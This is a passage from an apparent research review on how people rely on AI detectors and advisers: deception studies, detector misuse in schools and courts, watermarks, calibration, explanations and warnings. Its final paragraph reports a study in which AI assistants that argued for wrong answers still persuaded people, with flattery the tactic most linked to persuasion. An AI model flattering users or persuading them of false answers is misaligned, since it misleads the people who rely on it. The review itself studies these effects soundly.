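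Confidence was also uninformative in this experiment because the researchers assigned it at random. An "indecisive" verdict from the accurate model was as likely to be right as a "very confident" one. Someone who knew this would have answered about −39 to every accusation, which corresponds to an 89% chance of a lie. People underused the hesitant accusations most. Their answers fell 42 points short of this ideal, compared with 20 points for the very confident accusations, though they had no way of knowing that the model's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy.

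Loconte and colleagues scored how well people separated truths from lies by the area under the curve (AUC), the same measure as the AUROC used for detectors. In this study, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen true account is rated more truthful than a randomly chosen deceptive one, and guessing would give 0.5.

People with the accurate model reached an AUC of 0.76, while the model alone reached 0.90, so they would have done better by copying it. People with the weak model reached 0.57 and that model alone 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, even participants who knew the model was 89% accurate rated their own performance slightly above the model's. Across both groups, those who thought they were better than the model moved further from its verdicts. Participants earned nothing extra for accuracy, which may have made copying the model less attractive.

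### Telling people how good the advice is

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested whether disclosing an AI adviser's accuracy helps people use it. Their 545 participants read transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and only one is honest. Participants guessed who was honest in five transcripts, saw the AI's guess for each, and could then keep their own answer or switch. This order may matter, since Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that algorithmic flags helped people more when shown before a video than after it.

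The researchers chose transcripts so that the AI was right on one, two or three of the five. Half the participants learned its accuracy on those transcripts before deciding whether to switch. The switching figures below are shares of all transcripts, including those on which the participant and the AI already agreed, so they understate how often people switched when they disagreed with the AI.

| AI's accuracy | Participants knew it | Switched to the AI | Final accuracy | Change from first guesses |
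|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 22% | 26% | −5 points |
| 20% | Yes | 14% | 25% | No real change |
| 40% | No | 24% | 38% | −2 points |
| 40% | Yes | 17% | 44% | +2 points |
| 60% | No | 25% | 48% | +10 points |
| 60% | Yes | 23% | 46% | +10 points |

Participants who did not know the AI's accuracy switched about equally often whether that accuracy was high or low. Most expected the AI to be right on about three transcripts in five. People with the best adviser therefore learned nothing new when told its accuracy, while people with worse advisers learned that they had expected too much and switched less. Only the 5-point loss and the two 10-point gains were statistically reliable.

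Telling people the AI's accuracy reduced overreliance but did not eliminate underreliance. People who knew that the AI was right 60% of the time scored 46%, although they would have scored 60% by always accepting its answer. People who knew that it was right only 20% of the time, worse than guessing among three contestants, still switched to its answer in 14% of transcripts.

Disclosing accuracy may work less well for detectors used in practice. The participants learned the AI's exact accuracy on the five transcripts they judged, whereas a developer's figure comes from different items and may be far too high for those an editor receives. The task also required everyone to name one honest contestant and treat the other two as liars, so it cannot show whether disclosure makes people more or less willing to accuse someone of lying.

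### Verdicts about synthetic media

People seem to apply something like a truth default to AI-written text. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, had 647 Americans read an email in an imagined situation and rate the sender. People who learned that AI had written the message thought worse of the sender. People who were told nothing about AI formed almost the same impressions as those who knew the sender had written it. Yet 46% of participants had used AI to write messages themselves in the previous two weeks.

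People may seldom think of AI outside the laboratory either. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed comments on an AI-generated recording that circulated on social media during the conflict in Sudan. Only 10.3% of the comments mentioned AI, while 37% expressed distrust of the source. Many people rejected the post because it clashed with their politics, so their disbelief is weak evidence of whether they would accept a detector's verdict.

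Other evidence points towards suspicion, making it doubtful that people generally believe whatever they see or hear online. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants in which people more often rejected true information than accepted falsehoods. Listeners in Müller and Choong's study were also more suspicious of real recordings than listeners in 2021 were.

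People often call synthetic faces real, as the undergraduates in the study by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues did, but not necessarily because they trust anybody. *When fakes feel real* notes that some generated faces look more real to people than photographs do, which would produce the same answers. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' experiment accepted "synthetic" verdicts less often, but this is also hard to interpret without a baseline of unaided judgments. Reluctance to accuse someone is unlikely to explain this result, because the faces came with no author whom a verdict could harm.

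If that consequence matters, people should be less willing to accept a detector's verdict when it could harm an identifiable student or photographer than when it concerns an anonymous picture. None of the experiments described here varied whether the verdict could harm an identifiable person. In Du and colleagues' study, teachers gave lower marks to an essay with a high AI score, but the student was imaginary.

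Most people's reluctance to accuse writers of using AI may not protect writers much if a few people are willing to do it. Morgenstern and colleagues also studied 11,882 warnings that Wikipedia editors placed on pages they believed contained AI-generated text. Three of 797 editors placed about 70% of the warnings that the researchers could trace to an editor. Nearly half of all the warnings gave no reason.

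## Detector verdicts in schools, newsrooms, courts and on platforms

Outside the laboratory, a detector's verdict can lose a student a grade or a customer a refund, but nobody tells teachers, editors or judges afterwards whether it was right. Surveys count the people who use detectors but do not measure how closely those people follow the verdicts. Case reports are selective because the news covers students who overturn false accusations far more than correct accusations or undetected machine-written essays. Field evidence can still show what people do after a verdict and who is harmed when it is wrong.

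### Schools and universities

A 2025 national survey cited by Fortune (2026) found that 43% of American teachers of grades six to twelve regularly used AI detectors and another 27% had tried them. Surveys by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, found regular use of 68% in 2023–24, according to eSchool News (2024), and 39% in another year, according to K-12 Dive. These figures vary too much to show a trend.

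In the survey that K-12 Dive describes, one student in five said that they or someone they knew had faced an accusation of AI cheating that came without proof or later proved wrong. This figure isn't a rate of false accusations, since many respondents could know the same wrongly accused student.

Teachers turn to detectors partly because they have little else. In a survey described in *Rising Use of AI in Schools Comes With Big Downsides for Students* (Vilcarino and Langreo, 2025), 71% of teachers said that students' use of AI added the burden of working out whose work they were reading. Most American states have published AI guidance for schools, but few include concrete ways to prevent or detect cheating, according to *As students use AI to cheat, state guidelines offer teachers little help* (Altavena, 2026).

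Teachers have reason to be cautious both when a detector flags a text and when it passes one. Fortune describes a comparison of 14 detectors in which false positive rates ran as high as 50%. The detectors passed about 20% of AI-generated texts as human, 52% after somebody had edited them by hand, and 71% after another program had paraphrased them. At that last rate, a paraphrased AI text is at least 0.71 times as likely to pass as a human-written one, so passing is little evidence that a person wrote the text.

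NPR (2025) reported that a Maryland teacher sent 17-year-old Ailsa Ostovitz a screenshot that put the probability that she had used AI at 30.76%. Ostovitz denied using AI and asked the teacher to try another detector. The teacher did not answer and lowered her grade. About two months later, according to Ostovitz's mother, the teacher said they had never seen the message and no longer believed that Ostovitz had used AI. Edward Tian, co-founder of the detector company GPTZero, told NPR that a score below 50% on its detector means that a person probably wrote the text. If the Maryland score can be read the same way, it meant that Ostovitz probably had not used AI.

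John Grady, who teaches near Cleveland, runs every essay through GPTZero. When the score exceeds 50%, he checks the document's revision history to see how long the student worked and how many edits they made. If both look low, he asks the student whether they used AI. He estimates that about 75% of those who did admit it, and they then rewrite the essay for less credit. An admission is usually the best confirmation a teacher can get, although some students might confess falsely to end the matter. Grady's procedure gives him no reason to examine essays that score below 50%, so he won't learn from it how many machine-written ones get through.

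False alarms also affect students who are not currently accused of using AI. Ostovitz now runs all her homework through several detectors and rewrites the sentences they flag, which adds about half an hour to each assignment. Students who did use AI can do the same. As more students write to pass the software, a low score becomes weaker evidence of who wrote the essay.

School districts disagree about whether to buy detectors. Broward County, near Miami, is paying more than $550,000 for three years of Turnitin, a plagiarism checker that added AI detection in 2023. The district says the tool supports conversations rather than grading, and teachers have the final word. Turnitin warns that its score should not be the sole basis for action against a student. Prince George's County, where Ostovitz goes to school, does not pay for detectors and advises teachers against relying on them, but her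 teacher used one.

### An appeal against a score

In November 2024, a professor at Adelphi University in New York gave a zero to an essay by Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student, after Turnitin returned an AI score of 100%. The dispute led to a lawsuit against the university. According to Newsday, the university also thought the essay "too advanced" for a first-year student, while Newby attributed its style to his disabilities and the tutoring he received for them.

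Newby said he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant, but had not used AI to write the essay. His parents ran it through two other detectors, which both gave a 0% chance that AI wrote it, and he submitted the results. The university's academic integrity officer upheld the finding and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The same officer rejected his appeal.

The professor had meanwhile emailed Newby that he had expected the officer's team to study the file and make their own decision. In reply to the appeal, the officer said that a group of faculty had found the professor's evidence sufficient. The university's process seems to have added little to the professor's own judgement.

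In January 2026 a judge annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear Newby's record (Marber, 2026, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*). The judge gave four main reasons: the professor's email undermined the accusation, the university had not let Newby bring an adviser of his choice, the officer had ignored the two other detector results, and an appeal to the person who made the decision was not a real appeal.

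New York courts ask only whether a private university acted arbitrarily or broke its own rules, so Marber did not decide who wrote the essay. The opinion gives no error rate for any of the three detectors. The two 0% results deserved some weight, but less than they seem to, because Newby's parents had no reason to pass on an unfavourable result, and a 0% result is weak evidence if the detector misses many machine-written texts.

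Newby's family spent more than $100,000 on legal costs, according to EdScoop's *Student accused of AI plagiarism wins lawsuit against Adelphi University*. The penalty was a workshop, so most students in that position would presumably attend it and leave the finding on their record.

### Newsrooms and provenance data

An editor can sometimes check where an item came from instead of judging how it looks. The Reuters Institute's *A human wrote this* describes organisations that try to supply evidence of origin, with tools ranging from metadata to detectors, and says this is not easy. Provenance data includes Content Credentials, a cryptographic record that travels with a file, and hidden watermarks such as Google's SynthID, which the image generator adds to the picture itself.

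Metadata and watermarks are stronger evidence when present than when missing. Elmas (2026) notes in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* that social media platforms often strip metadata from uploads. Some generators add no watermark, and anyone can remove one by having a second program slightly repaint the picture, according to Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) in *Can You Trust What You See?*. A missing watermark is therefore little evidence that a picture is genuine. A watermark also doesn't prove that a picture is AI-generated, because someone could forge one on a real photograph to discredit it. Elmas cites research in which attackers who knew how a watermark worked could remove or forge it more than 80% of the time.

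In February 2026 a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 150 people, and Iran released video as evidence that the missile was American. The case opens CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, which features Hany Farid, an expert on digital manipulation. Viewers cannot repeat a forensic examination, so they have to decide how far to trust the expert and the broadcaster. A wrong verdict mainly harms people outside the newsroom, here the bereaved families or whoever is wrongly blamed.

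Farid estimates that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake. If half of the items a good detector checked were fake, nearly all the items it flagged would be fake. But the share of fakes among pictures sent to a newspaper may be quite different.

### Asking a chatbot whether a picture is real

Tan and colleagues measured how well people and general-purpose AI models judge whether photographs of the kind submitted in everyday disputes are genuine. The photographs showed things like damaged goods, dented cars and receipts. The researchers collected 200 genuine photographs and had six image generators each make a counterpart to every one, for a total of 1,200 fakes. Each of 136 adults judged 20 images, half of them genuine, and four AI models judged all 1,400.

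The last column of the table is the likelihood ratio of a "real" verdict, calculated from the other rates. A lower ratio means a more reassuring verdict.

| Judge | Genuine photographs called fake | Fakes caught, all generators | Fakes caught, Gemini 3 Pro Image | Likelihood ratio of "real" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 35.8% | 65.4% | 48.5% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 57.8% | 14.0% | 0.42 |
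| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% | 53.8% | 7.0% | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0% | 32.4% | 1.0% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 32.2% | 1.5% | 0.68 |

Chatbots' "real" verdicts on pictures were about as informative as those of members of the public. If half the pictures are fake, a picture that GPT-5.1 calls real has a 40% chance of being fake, compared with 30% for Gemini 3 Flash and 35% for an average participant. For fakes made by Gemini 3 Pro Image, the models' "real" verdicts were almost uninformative.

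A "fake" verdict from a chatbot was much stronger evidence. None of the models rejected any of the 200 genuine photographs. Even if their true false positive rate were 1.5%, about the highest that fits this result, the average model would be about 29 times as likely to flag a fake as a genuine photograph. The false positive rate could be higher on other photographs, because these came from public datasets and web searches, and the models may have seen some of them in training. Newer models may do better, although Gemini 3.8 Flash also raised few false alarms and missed many fakes in Yu and colleagues' test.

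The models' confidence ratings were of little help in telling when they were wrong. On average, the models rated their confidence at 6.4 to 6.8 out of 7. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when its confidence was 5 and 29% of the time when it was 7. Part of that reversal arises because six in seven images in the collection were fake, so a model that confidently called most images real would often be wrong.

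The models' explanations were no better guide. In 96% of the cases where GPT-5.1 classified an image as real, its explanation relied on stock phrases, such as natural textures and no visible AI artefacts. One participant rejected a fake image of burnt toast with freshly diced tomatoes because nobody would serve that, but all four models confidently classified it as real. People who give a chatbot's verdict extra weight because it comes with an explanation may be responding to sentences that would fit almost any photograph.

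Asking a second chatbot adds less information than it seems to. All four models missed the same 38.8% of fakes, whereas four independent judges with the same average hit rate would all miss about 10%. The models' errors were only weakly related to people's errors. A parent who runs one essay through several text detectors may also learn less than expected from the extra checks if the detectors look for similar patterns.

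### Courts and small claims

People in Tan and colleagues' experiment missed fakes about as often as they rejected genuine evidence, but the balance varied with the kind of evidence. They were most suspicious of receipts, calling 51.3% of the real ones fake and missing 29.1% of the fake ones, so they were only 1.4 times as likely to call a fake receipt fake as a real one. They mentioned creases, warping and uneven text, which are normal on thermal paper. With photographs of damaged electronics, they missed 43.1% of the fakes and rejected 31.2% of the real pictures.

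The participants' accuracy rose with their confidence, from about 30% at a confidence of 2 out of 7 to 82% at 7, a closer link than in the studies of faces and voices. The fastest fifth of answers were 72% correct and the slowest fifth 61%, probably because people spent longest on the pictures they could not decide about.

These results do not show how well a judge or juror would do, because the participants had no legal or forensic training and saw none of the testimony, case files or records of who had handled the picture that a court can use. Three detectors built for AI images did worse than the participants, catching 0%, 1.2% and 9.2% of the fakes. These detectors date from 2020 to 2023, so they are a poor guide to what a forensic laboratory would use now.

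Tan and colleagues cite a California case in which the court rejected an AI-generated video of a supposed witness and penalised its submission. In a trial like that, the other side can demand the original file or question the person shown. Newby's case suggests a court may settle a dispute without deciding whether the detector was right. The opinion mentions no expert witness on that question.

Small disputes rarely justify hiring an expert. Tan and colleagues describe customers who allegedly sent sellers AI-altered pictures of rotten or damaged goods to get refunds, while the shopping platforms said they could not tell whether the pictures were altered. The platform decides these disputes, but the seller loses money if it misses a fake, and an honest customer does if it wrongly flags a real picture. Tan and colleagues argue that courts should treat all visual evidence as open to challenge,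 and combine trained reviewers, AI screening and provenance data. They acknowledge that people facing genuine evidence can exploit the same doubts to dismiss it.

### Labels that people see without asking

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required disclosure of realistic AI-generated images that could pass as authentic. The European Commission offers a disclosure icon but warns that using it does not by itself establish compliance, according to Pipeline Mag's *AI Images Only Lose Trust Once Someone Suspects They're Fake* (2026), an AI-written article. A disclosure is better evidence than a detector's verdict because it comes from someone who knows how the image was made. But people who want to deceive have no reason to disclose, so a missing label is weak evidence that an image is genuine.

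*AI labels changed how consumers judged food images in three experiments* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that people said they were less likely to buy food when its picture carried an AI label, especially when the food was expensive. Yang, Liu and colleagues found a less clear result, according to Pipeline Mag, when they showed 276 people a product page for a power bank or a perfume. An AI label made the power bank's picture seem less authentic, but the effect was only just significant and disappeared when the researchers combined the two products. The label also had a separate positive effect on people's intention to buy. Labelling a picture as human-made had no effect. Nielsen Norman Group's *When Should You Disclose AI Use?* concludes that reactions depend on the audience, the context, and how much AI contributed.

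### Suspicion of genuine work

Pipeline Mag describes an experiment published in August 2026 by Nielsen Norman Group, a firm that studies how people use websites. Seventy-seven American adults saw versions of a consulting firm's homepage that differed only in the main photograph. Three pictures came from ChatGPT Images 2.0 and three from stock libraries. After ten seconds, participants rated how much they trusted the company, without knowing which pictures were AI-generated. Ratings were similar for the two kinds of picture.

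But participants who suspected that a picture was AI-generated rated the site worse, even when it was real. One dismissed a real photograph of real people as "fake/AI generated". The firm did not report how many participants were suspicious or test the difference for significance. The causation could also run the other way, since people who dislike a website may be more likely to call its pictures fake.

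People who are suspicious but can't reliably tell real work from fake will often doubt genuine work. Das found in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that American adults recognised AI images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, but those from models released since 2025 only 54%. If people respond by growing warier, they will catch more fakes but also reject more real images.

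Elmas studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community whose members judge whether pictures and videos are real. Some members post items whose origin they already know, and a bot reveals the answer after 12 hours. Elmas compared the answer with the community's view for 285 such posts. The community was right about 72.3% of them. It called 55 of 166 real items AI-generated (33%) and missed 24 of 119 AI-generated ones (20%).

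Over about a year, the odds that the community would misjudge a real item rose by about 16% a month. Its accuracy on AI-generated items seemed to improve at a similar rate. Members had become more suspicious, but their overall accuracy did not change reliably. The 33% may overstate how often they reject ordinary pictures, because members who set puzzles can choose real pictures that look fake.

About 70% of the reasons members gave concerned visible or audible features, and 4% concerned the item's source. The bot's summaries of the discussions mentioned the source 4.3 times as often as individual comments did, which suggests that discussion brings out better evidence than most members offer on their own.

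On online platforms, accusations of AI use often go unresolved. *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (2024) counted 7,322 comments alleging AI use on 4,375 posts in Reddit's art communities. The users who made the posts had acknowledged using AI in only 576 of them. Nobody knows how many of the other 3,799 posts were accused correctly. Of these, 2,894 were in communities that ban AI images, where a false accusation can do an artist more harm.

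Writers face similar claims. *The rise of AI suspicion* (De Vos, 2026) mentions an analysis claiming that AI wrote 60% of the bestselling novel *Daggermouth*. Readers cannot check this figure from the book alone, and if it is wrong, it harms the novelist. The novelist's drafts and revision history, the kind of record Grady consults before speaking to a student, would be better evidence than another detector's score.

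## Trials that change what people are told about the detector

A school or newsroom that cannot improve its detector can still show staff the detector's accuracy, a confidence figure or reason for each verdict, or a warning. It can also let them practise on items of known origin. Researchers have tested all of these, mostly on tasks other than judging authenticity.

Changing what people are told about a detector can change how much they rely on it without making them better at spotting its errors. They have improved only if the gap widens between how often they switch to right verdicts and how often they switch to wrong ones. Berger and colleagues use this comparison.

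### Stating the software's accuracy

In Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, some with help from a program that was right 87% of the time. People working alone were right 51% of the time. Accuracy was 62% among those who saw the program's verdict and 75% among those who were also told it was about 87% accurate.

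Other groups read a false claim that the same program was about 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. People followed it only slightly less as the claimed accuracy fell. Even a claim of 50% accuracy, which is equivalent to guessing on a yes-or-no question, led people to score higher than those who saw no figure. When the researchers added that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times", people followed the program about 10% less, and the effect of stating an accuracy disappeared. Participants seem to have taken any percentage as a sign of quality until the researchers explained what it meant.

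Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, had 175 adults compare the sizes of crowds and identify similar-looking animals with a program's help. Four kinds of information about the program all raised trust in its recommendations. People trusted wrong recommendations even on tasks they usually got right, and even when the information showed that the program had low confidence in them.

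People cannot use a detector's overall accuracy to identify which verdicts are wrong, because the figure is the same for every item. At best, knowing it helps them rely on the detector the right amount overall, as disclosure partly did for the *To Tell the Truth* participants. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) cites an experiment in which a high stated accuracy raised trust, but less so once users had experienced lower accuracy.

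### Confidence in each verdict

A detector's confidence varies from item to item, so showing it could help people decide which verdicts to accept. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested this by having 72 people predict from census details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. People alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. Some participants also read how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

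People who saw this figure switched to the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, and seemed to switch less often when it was below 60%. People who didn't see it switched about equally often at every confidence level. Yet seeing the figure did not make people's final answers more accurate. When the model was unsure, people did no better than it did, and when it was confident, they had usually given the same answer already. Similarly, a low confidence score on a heavily compressed photograph helps an editor only if the editor can judge that photograph better than the detector. With nine people in each of the eight groups, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy.

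Hedged wording may lower people's acceptance of an AI's answers without making their own answers more accurate. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues that found this.

### Calibrating a score against outcomes

A detector's confidence score can guide people only if it matches how often the detector is right. To calibrate the score, a developer runs the detector on items of known origin, groups them by score, and counts the synthetic items in each group. For example, the developer might use 1,000 photographs, 193 of them synthetic.

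| Detector's score | Photographs | Synthetic | Share synthetic | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 400 | 8 | 2% | 2% |
| 20–40% | 200 | 20 | 10% | 10% |
| 40–60% | 100 | 25 | 25% | 22.5% |
| 60–80% | 100 | 20 | 20% | 22.5% |
| 80–100% | 200 | 120 | 60% | 60% |

The detector's scores overstate how likely a photograph is to be synthetic. Only 60% of photographs that score around 90% are synthetic. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between score and outcome across score bands, weighted by the number of items in each band. With the middle of each band as its score, the gaps are 8, 20, 25, 50 and 30 points, and the weighted average is about 21.

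The last column uses isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the observed share of synthetic photographs but never gives a higher score a lower probability. The 60–80% band contains proportionally fewer synthetic photographs than the band below it, so the method merges the two bands, where 45 of 200 photographs are synthetic. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) used isotonic regression in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* because their text classifier was accurate but its confidence scores were poorly calibrated.

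Calibration doesn't make a detector better at telling synthetic photographs from authentic ones. A program that gave every photograph here a score of 19.3% would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell any of them apart. Calibrated scores are also accurate only where the share of synthetic photographs is similar.

### When the stated confidence is wrong

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people which of three American cities a photograph showed, then showed them an AI's answer and confidence before they decided. Every version of the AI was right 70% of the time, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%. In one experiment, 126 people got no help in judging whether that confidence was accurate. In another, the researchers told 126 people whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident,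 and gave them feedback on ten practice pictures. Neither experiment gave feedback on the 30 main pictures.

| Average stated confidence | Told about calibration | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | No | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | No | 70% | 7.2 points |
| 60% | Yes | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | Yes | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | Yes | 46% | 8.0 points |

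Without help, only 29% of people recognised that the underconfident AI understated its confidence, and 26% recognised that the overconfident one overstated it. Most trusted the stated confidence. They accepted more wrong advice from the overconfident AI and rejected more correct advice from the underconfident one.

With help, about three quarters of people recognised the miscalibration, but their accuracy improved no more than it did without help. They adopted the overconfident AI's advice only 46% of the time, less often than people adopted advice from an equally accurate, well-calibrated AI. People who lost faith in the confidence figures also lost faith in the answers. The researchers' wording may have contributed, because their example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one.

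People can learn to correct for a misleading score if they see enough outcomes. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each judged 50 times whether an AI had correctly named the more numerous colour in a cloud of dots. The colours were in fact equally numerous, so the AI's confidence was the only clue, and participants learned after each judgement whether they were right. Between the first ten and the last ten trials, participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 87% with an overconfident AI and from 62% to 88% with an underconfident one. With another AI, which was more often right when it was less confident, accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants never learned the pattern.

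Li and Steyvers describe how people convert stated confidence into belief with the equation

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here c is the AI's stated confidence, and v is the person's estimate of the chance that the AI is right. Baseline trust is b, and w is how strongly the person responds to changes in confidence. At the start, the average b was 0.60, so participants took a stated 50% to mean about 65%. After each outcome, the model adjusts b and w in proportion to how surprising the outcome was. With an overconfident AI, the person has to lower b. With the reversed AI, w has to become negative, which requires giving up the idea that more confidence means more accuracy.

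### Explanations

When an AI is much more accurate than the people using it, anything that makes them follow it more will raise their scores. Bansal and colleagues noticed that this was true of the studies supporting researchers' earlier expectation that explanations would help people spot an AI's mistakes by exposing bad reasoning. Lai and Tan's experiment is an example. When the program highlighted the words that influenced it most, people followed 78.7% of its verdicts and scored 72.5%. These figures imply that they followed about 79% of its right verdicts and 74% of its wrong ones. Highlighting random words also made people follow the program more.

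Bansal and colleagues chose items on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered law-school admission questions. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw its explanation scored 88%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, even when a person had written them. On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

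Some later studies found that explanations made people more confident but not more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants scored 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, but only the explanation raised their confidence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. By contrast, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that explaining an AI's verdict or its uncertainty changed neither people's confidence nor how much they said they relied on it.

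Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check. In the maze-solving experiments reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation easy to follow. Explanations that were harder to understand increased overreliance, and larger bonuses for accuracy reduced it. The researchers concluded that overreliance is partly a strategic choice, which is consistent with the sensible-delegation account of human operators. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing specific evidence from a quiz question increased appropriate switching by 12%. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of chatbot studies, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin found that citing sources tended to reduce reliance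 on wrong answers, while explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

### Explaining a verdict on authenticity

Checking the reasons for a verdict on authenticity rarely shows whether the verdict is right, whereas anyone can check an explanation of a maze route by following it to the exit. Creo and Ranganath's text detector, TELL, flagged a passage saying that a network system uses two servers, "with one acting as both the server and the other as the client". A reader can see that the sentence makes no sense, but people write nonsensical sentences too. To check the verdict, the reader would need to know how much more often such mistakes occur in machine-written text.

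Most tests of detectors that explain their verdicts evaluate the explanations rather than the decisions people make with them. Creo and Ranganath report that TELL's explanations won 72.3% of comparisons on qualities such as concreteness and plausibility. In a test reported in *XPlainVerse* (2026), a large collection of images with explanations, raters found a simple explanation more useful 46.5% of the time and a detailed one 38.3%. *NotAI.AI* (2026) lets people see whether a verdict on a text rests on several signals or mainly on one fragile cue, and reliance on one such cue could be a good reason to doubt the verdict. Its developers evaluated the system on human-written, machine-written and deliberately disguised texts. *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge* (2026) leaves to future work whether explanations help users verify a verdict.

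Explanations may also be least reliable where people most need them. Many image detectors produce a heat map of the regions that supposedly drove the verdict. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) tested such maps by removing regions and measuring how much the detector's score changed. The maps matched the detector's behaviour for generators whose fakes it could tell from real images, but not for those whose fakes it couldn't. Across 20 generators, the correlation between how well the detector identified fakes and how well the maps matched its behaviour was 0.94. An editor given a wrong verdict might therefore see a map highlighting regions that had nothing to do with that verdict.

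### Warnings and friction

Some designers use cognitive forcing, which requires people to do something before they accept advice, such as give their own answer or wait, so that they think first. Buçinca and colleagues tested it on nutrition decisions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). When the AI was wrong, people rejected its suggestion more often with cognitive forcing than with explanations alone. However, overall performance did not significantly improve, and people still did worse than the AI alone. Participants also found the system more complex.

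*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three interventions in a randomised trial with 400 people. Each person answered two difficult law-school admission questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose advice that was right on about half the law questions. One group saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information. Another saw the advice with its least certain words in red or pink, and a third saw reasoning that implied an answer without stating it.

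The table shows how often people switched on the law questions when the advice differed from their first answer.

| Advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

All three groups followed wrong advice less often than the plain-advice group. But only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice followed, and not for the jars. When the answer was only implied, people moved towards helpful estimates 67% of the time instead of 91%, and towards unhelpful ones 57% of the time instead of 85%.

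The disclaimer's success is weak evidence. Bo and colleagues compared that ratio between an intervention and plain advice 12 times, counting three ways of defining reliance for the jars, and this was the only significant result (p = 0.04). One such result could easily occur by chance. The disclaimer also did not significantly improve people's final accuracy, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer that never changes. Blanchard and colleagues also found general warnings among the weakest interventions. In one of the studies they reviewed, the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, describing where an AI tends to fail worked better.

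Bo and colleagues also found that, on the law questions, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected advice than after they had made the right choice.

### Feedback and practice

*Fooling the Mind Twice* tested whether telling people the correct answers improves their own judgement of deepfakes. The 110 participants judged 40 videos from each of two collections, learning after each judgement whether the video was real. They then judged the same videos again. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0% on one collection and from 59.5% to 68.2% on the other.

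These gains are small, given that anyone who remembered the answers would have scored 100%. Participants changed about three judgements in ten, sometimes from right to wrong. They caught more fakes the second time but wrongly flagged real videos as often as before. After both rounds, their confidence was still about 12 to 13 points above their average accuracy. Everyone received feedback, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the feedback and how much from seeing the videos twice.

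Feedback has a larger effect on whom people trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without feedback, the reliable assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%.

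People relied heavily on all the assistants at first, and trust fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. In a further experiment with feedback, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. A good record also helped AI advisers more than human ones. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, which is a reason to be careful with detectors that converse.

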